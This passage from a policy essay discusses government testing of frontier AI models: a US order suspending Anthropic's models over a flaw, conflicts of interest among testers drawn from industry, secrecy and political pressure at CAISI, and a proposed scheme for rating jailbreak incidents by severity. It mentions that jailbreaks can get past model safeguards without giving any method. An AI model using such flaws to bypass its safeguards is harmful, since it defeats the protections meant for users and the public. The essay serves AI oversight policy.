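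Using that threat could also make developers less open. Ben Murphy of the think tank IFP warned that the order might discourage them from telling the government about their models. A company that reports a flaw and then loses its product for 18 days will be more reluctant to report the next one. But a company that conceals a flaw may be punished more harshly if Amazon or another rival finds it. Just Security notes that in 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden's scheme for collecting developers' own safety test results, which could have given officials more information before the dispute.

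The order also cut off foreign testers. Most staff at UK AISI, which had helped test Fable before launch, are foreign nationals under American law. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's technology, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026). Under a similar order today, the Commission could demand access to a model under Article 92 while the US government threatened to prosecute the company for granting it.

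### Hiring testers from the industry

Governments have recruited many of their best testers from developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, and UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such recruits know how companies train models and where a test might go wrong, so a developer would find it harder to mislead them. But they may also share their former colleagues' assumptions or hope to return to the industry, where salaries can be several times higher.

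Ethics rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. American officials generally have to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year unless their agency authorises them to take part, and they can't work on matters that affect the value of their own shares. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a year away from one company's models is a serious handicap. The rules also do little about an official's friendships or beliefs.

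Secondments, in which employees work temporarily for the government and then return to their company, raise a sharper conflict because the employees know that the company will decide their next promotion. The main American programme for borrowing outside staff, under a 1970 law, covers universities, nonprofits and state and local governments, but not ordinary companies. But in June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer, and they kept their company jobs. Anthropic has promised to send technical staff to work alongside government evaluators while they test its models. This is not formally a secondment, but it raises a similar problem, because engineers who could fix a broken test in an hour could also steer the testers away from an awkward line of inquiry, perhaps without meaning to.

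Research on officials who later join the companies they oversee gives mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers who left the US financial regulator for firms defending companies against it had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to show their skill. How the hope of an industry job affects officials' work may depend on whether employers value favours or ability. A testing institute can encourage employers to value ability by publishing its methods and crediting staff for the flaws they find. It can also let seconded engineers explain a model and repair equipment, but not score their own company's results.

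### Cost, secrecy, politics and speed

Testing every frontier model properly would cost far more than CAISI has, but the $100 million a year that Obernolte suggested is less than a fifth of 1 percent of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in its latest funding round. Finding enough skilled people would be harder than finding the money. Even with both, nobody would have to act on the findings, because no American developer or agency has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

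There is a case for keeping attack methods secret, because a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals. But the administration has withheld much more than that. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration finished planning voluntary hacking tests for American models on August 3, but did not immediately say what they would measure or how it would report the results. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still had not published the framework. An agency could publish its scoring rules, the names of the models it tested and a grade for each, while keeping the attack methods secret.

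Selective secrecy also creates bias. The evaluations NIST lists from after June are of Chinese models, so officials and the public can study CAISI's evidence about foreign rivals but little of its evidence about American companies. This suits American developers, whether or not anyone intended it.

Testers can also come under pressure from the politicians they work for. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, partly because of the administration's hostility to the company, according to Transformer. His ties to Anthropic were a reasonable concern, but the administration could have kept him out of decisions about the company instead. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, has since complained of unpredictable leadership at CAISI and of reports that it no longer publishes findings on how Chinese models manipulate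 content. The order against Anthropic also followed a bitter dispute over military use of its models. Officials said the order and the dispute were unrelated, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked them.

Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder to close, though a president could still influence its leadership and priorities. A second tester that answers to another government offers a different protection. If UK AISI and CAISI examine the same model and only one finds a serious flaw, US officials will have to explain the difference. This works only if American export controls allow the British testers access to the model.

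The last objection is that governments are too slow, since a model can be out of date before a careful report appears. But in the Fable case, the government acted about a day after Jassy's call and took much longer to settle how serious the flaw was. Acting before the tests are finished can be sensible. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a flaw is serious, that a serious flaw would cause $200 million of harm a day, and that withdrawing the model costs its users and developer $10 million a day. The expected harm from leaving the model available is $20 million a day, which is more than the cost of withdrawing it, so the government should suspend it until the tests are finished. If the flaw turns out to be minor, a three-day suspension will have cost $30 million and an 18-day suspension $180 million.

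CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a permanent process, run by CAISI and the NSA, to do such checks quickly. The two agencies would receive each report, reproduce the flaw, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. The rating would depend on how many kinds of dangerous request the jailbreak unlocks, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how harmful the results are and how many people could obtain it. The government would then choose a response based on the rating, from a repair to a complete shutdown. Anthropic is drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies know a great deal about jailbreaks, but each would benefit from a scale that rates flaws in its own models as minor, so the government should test the scale on past cases before adopting it.
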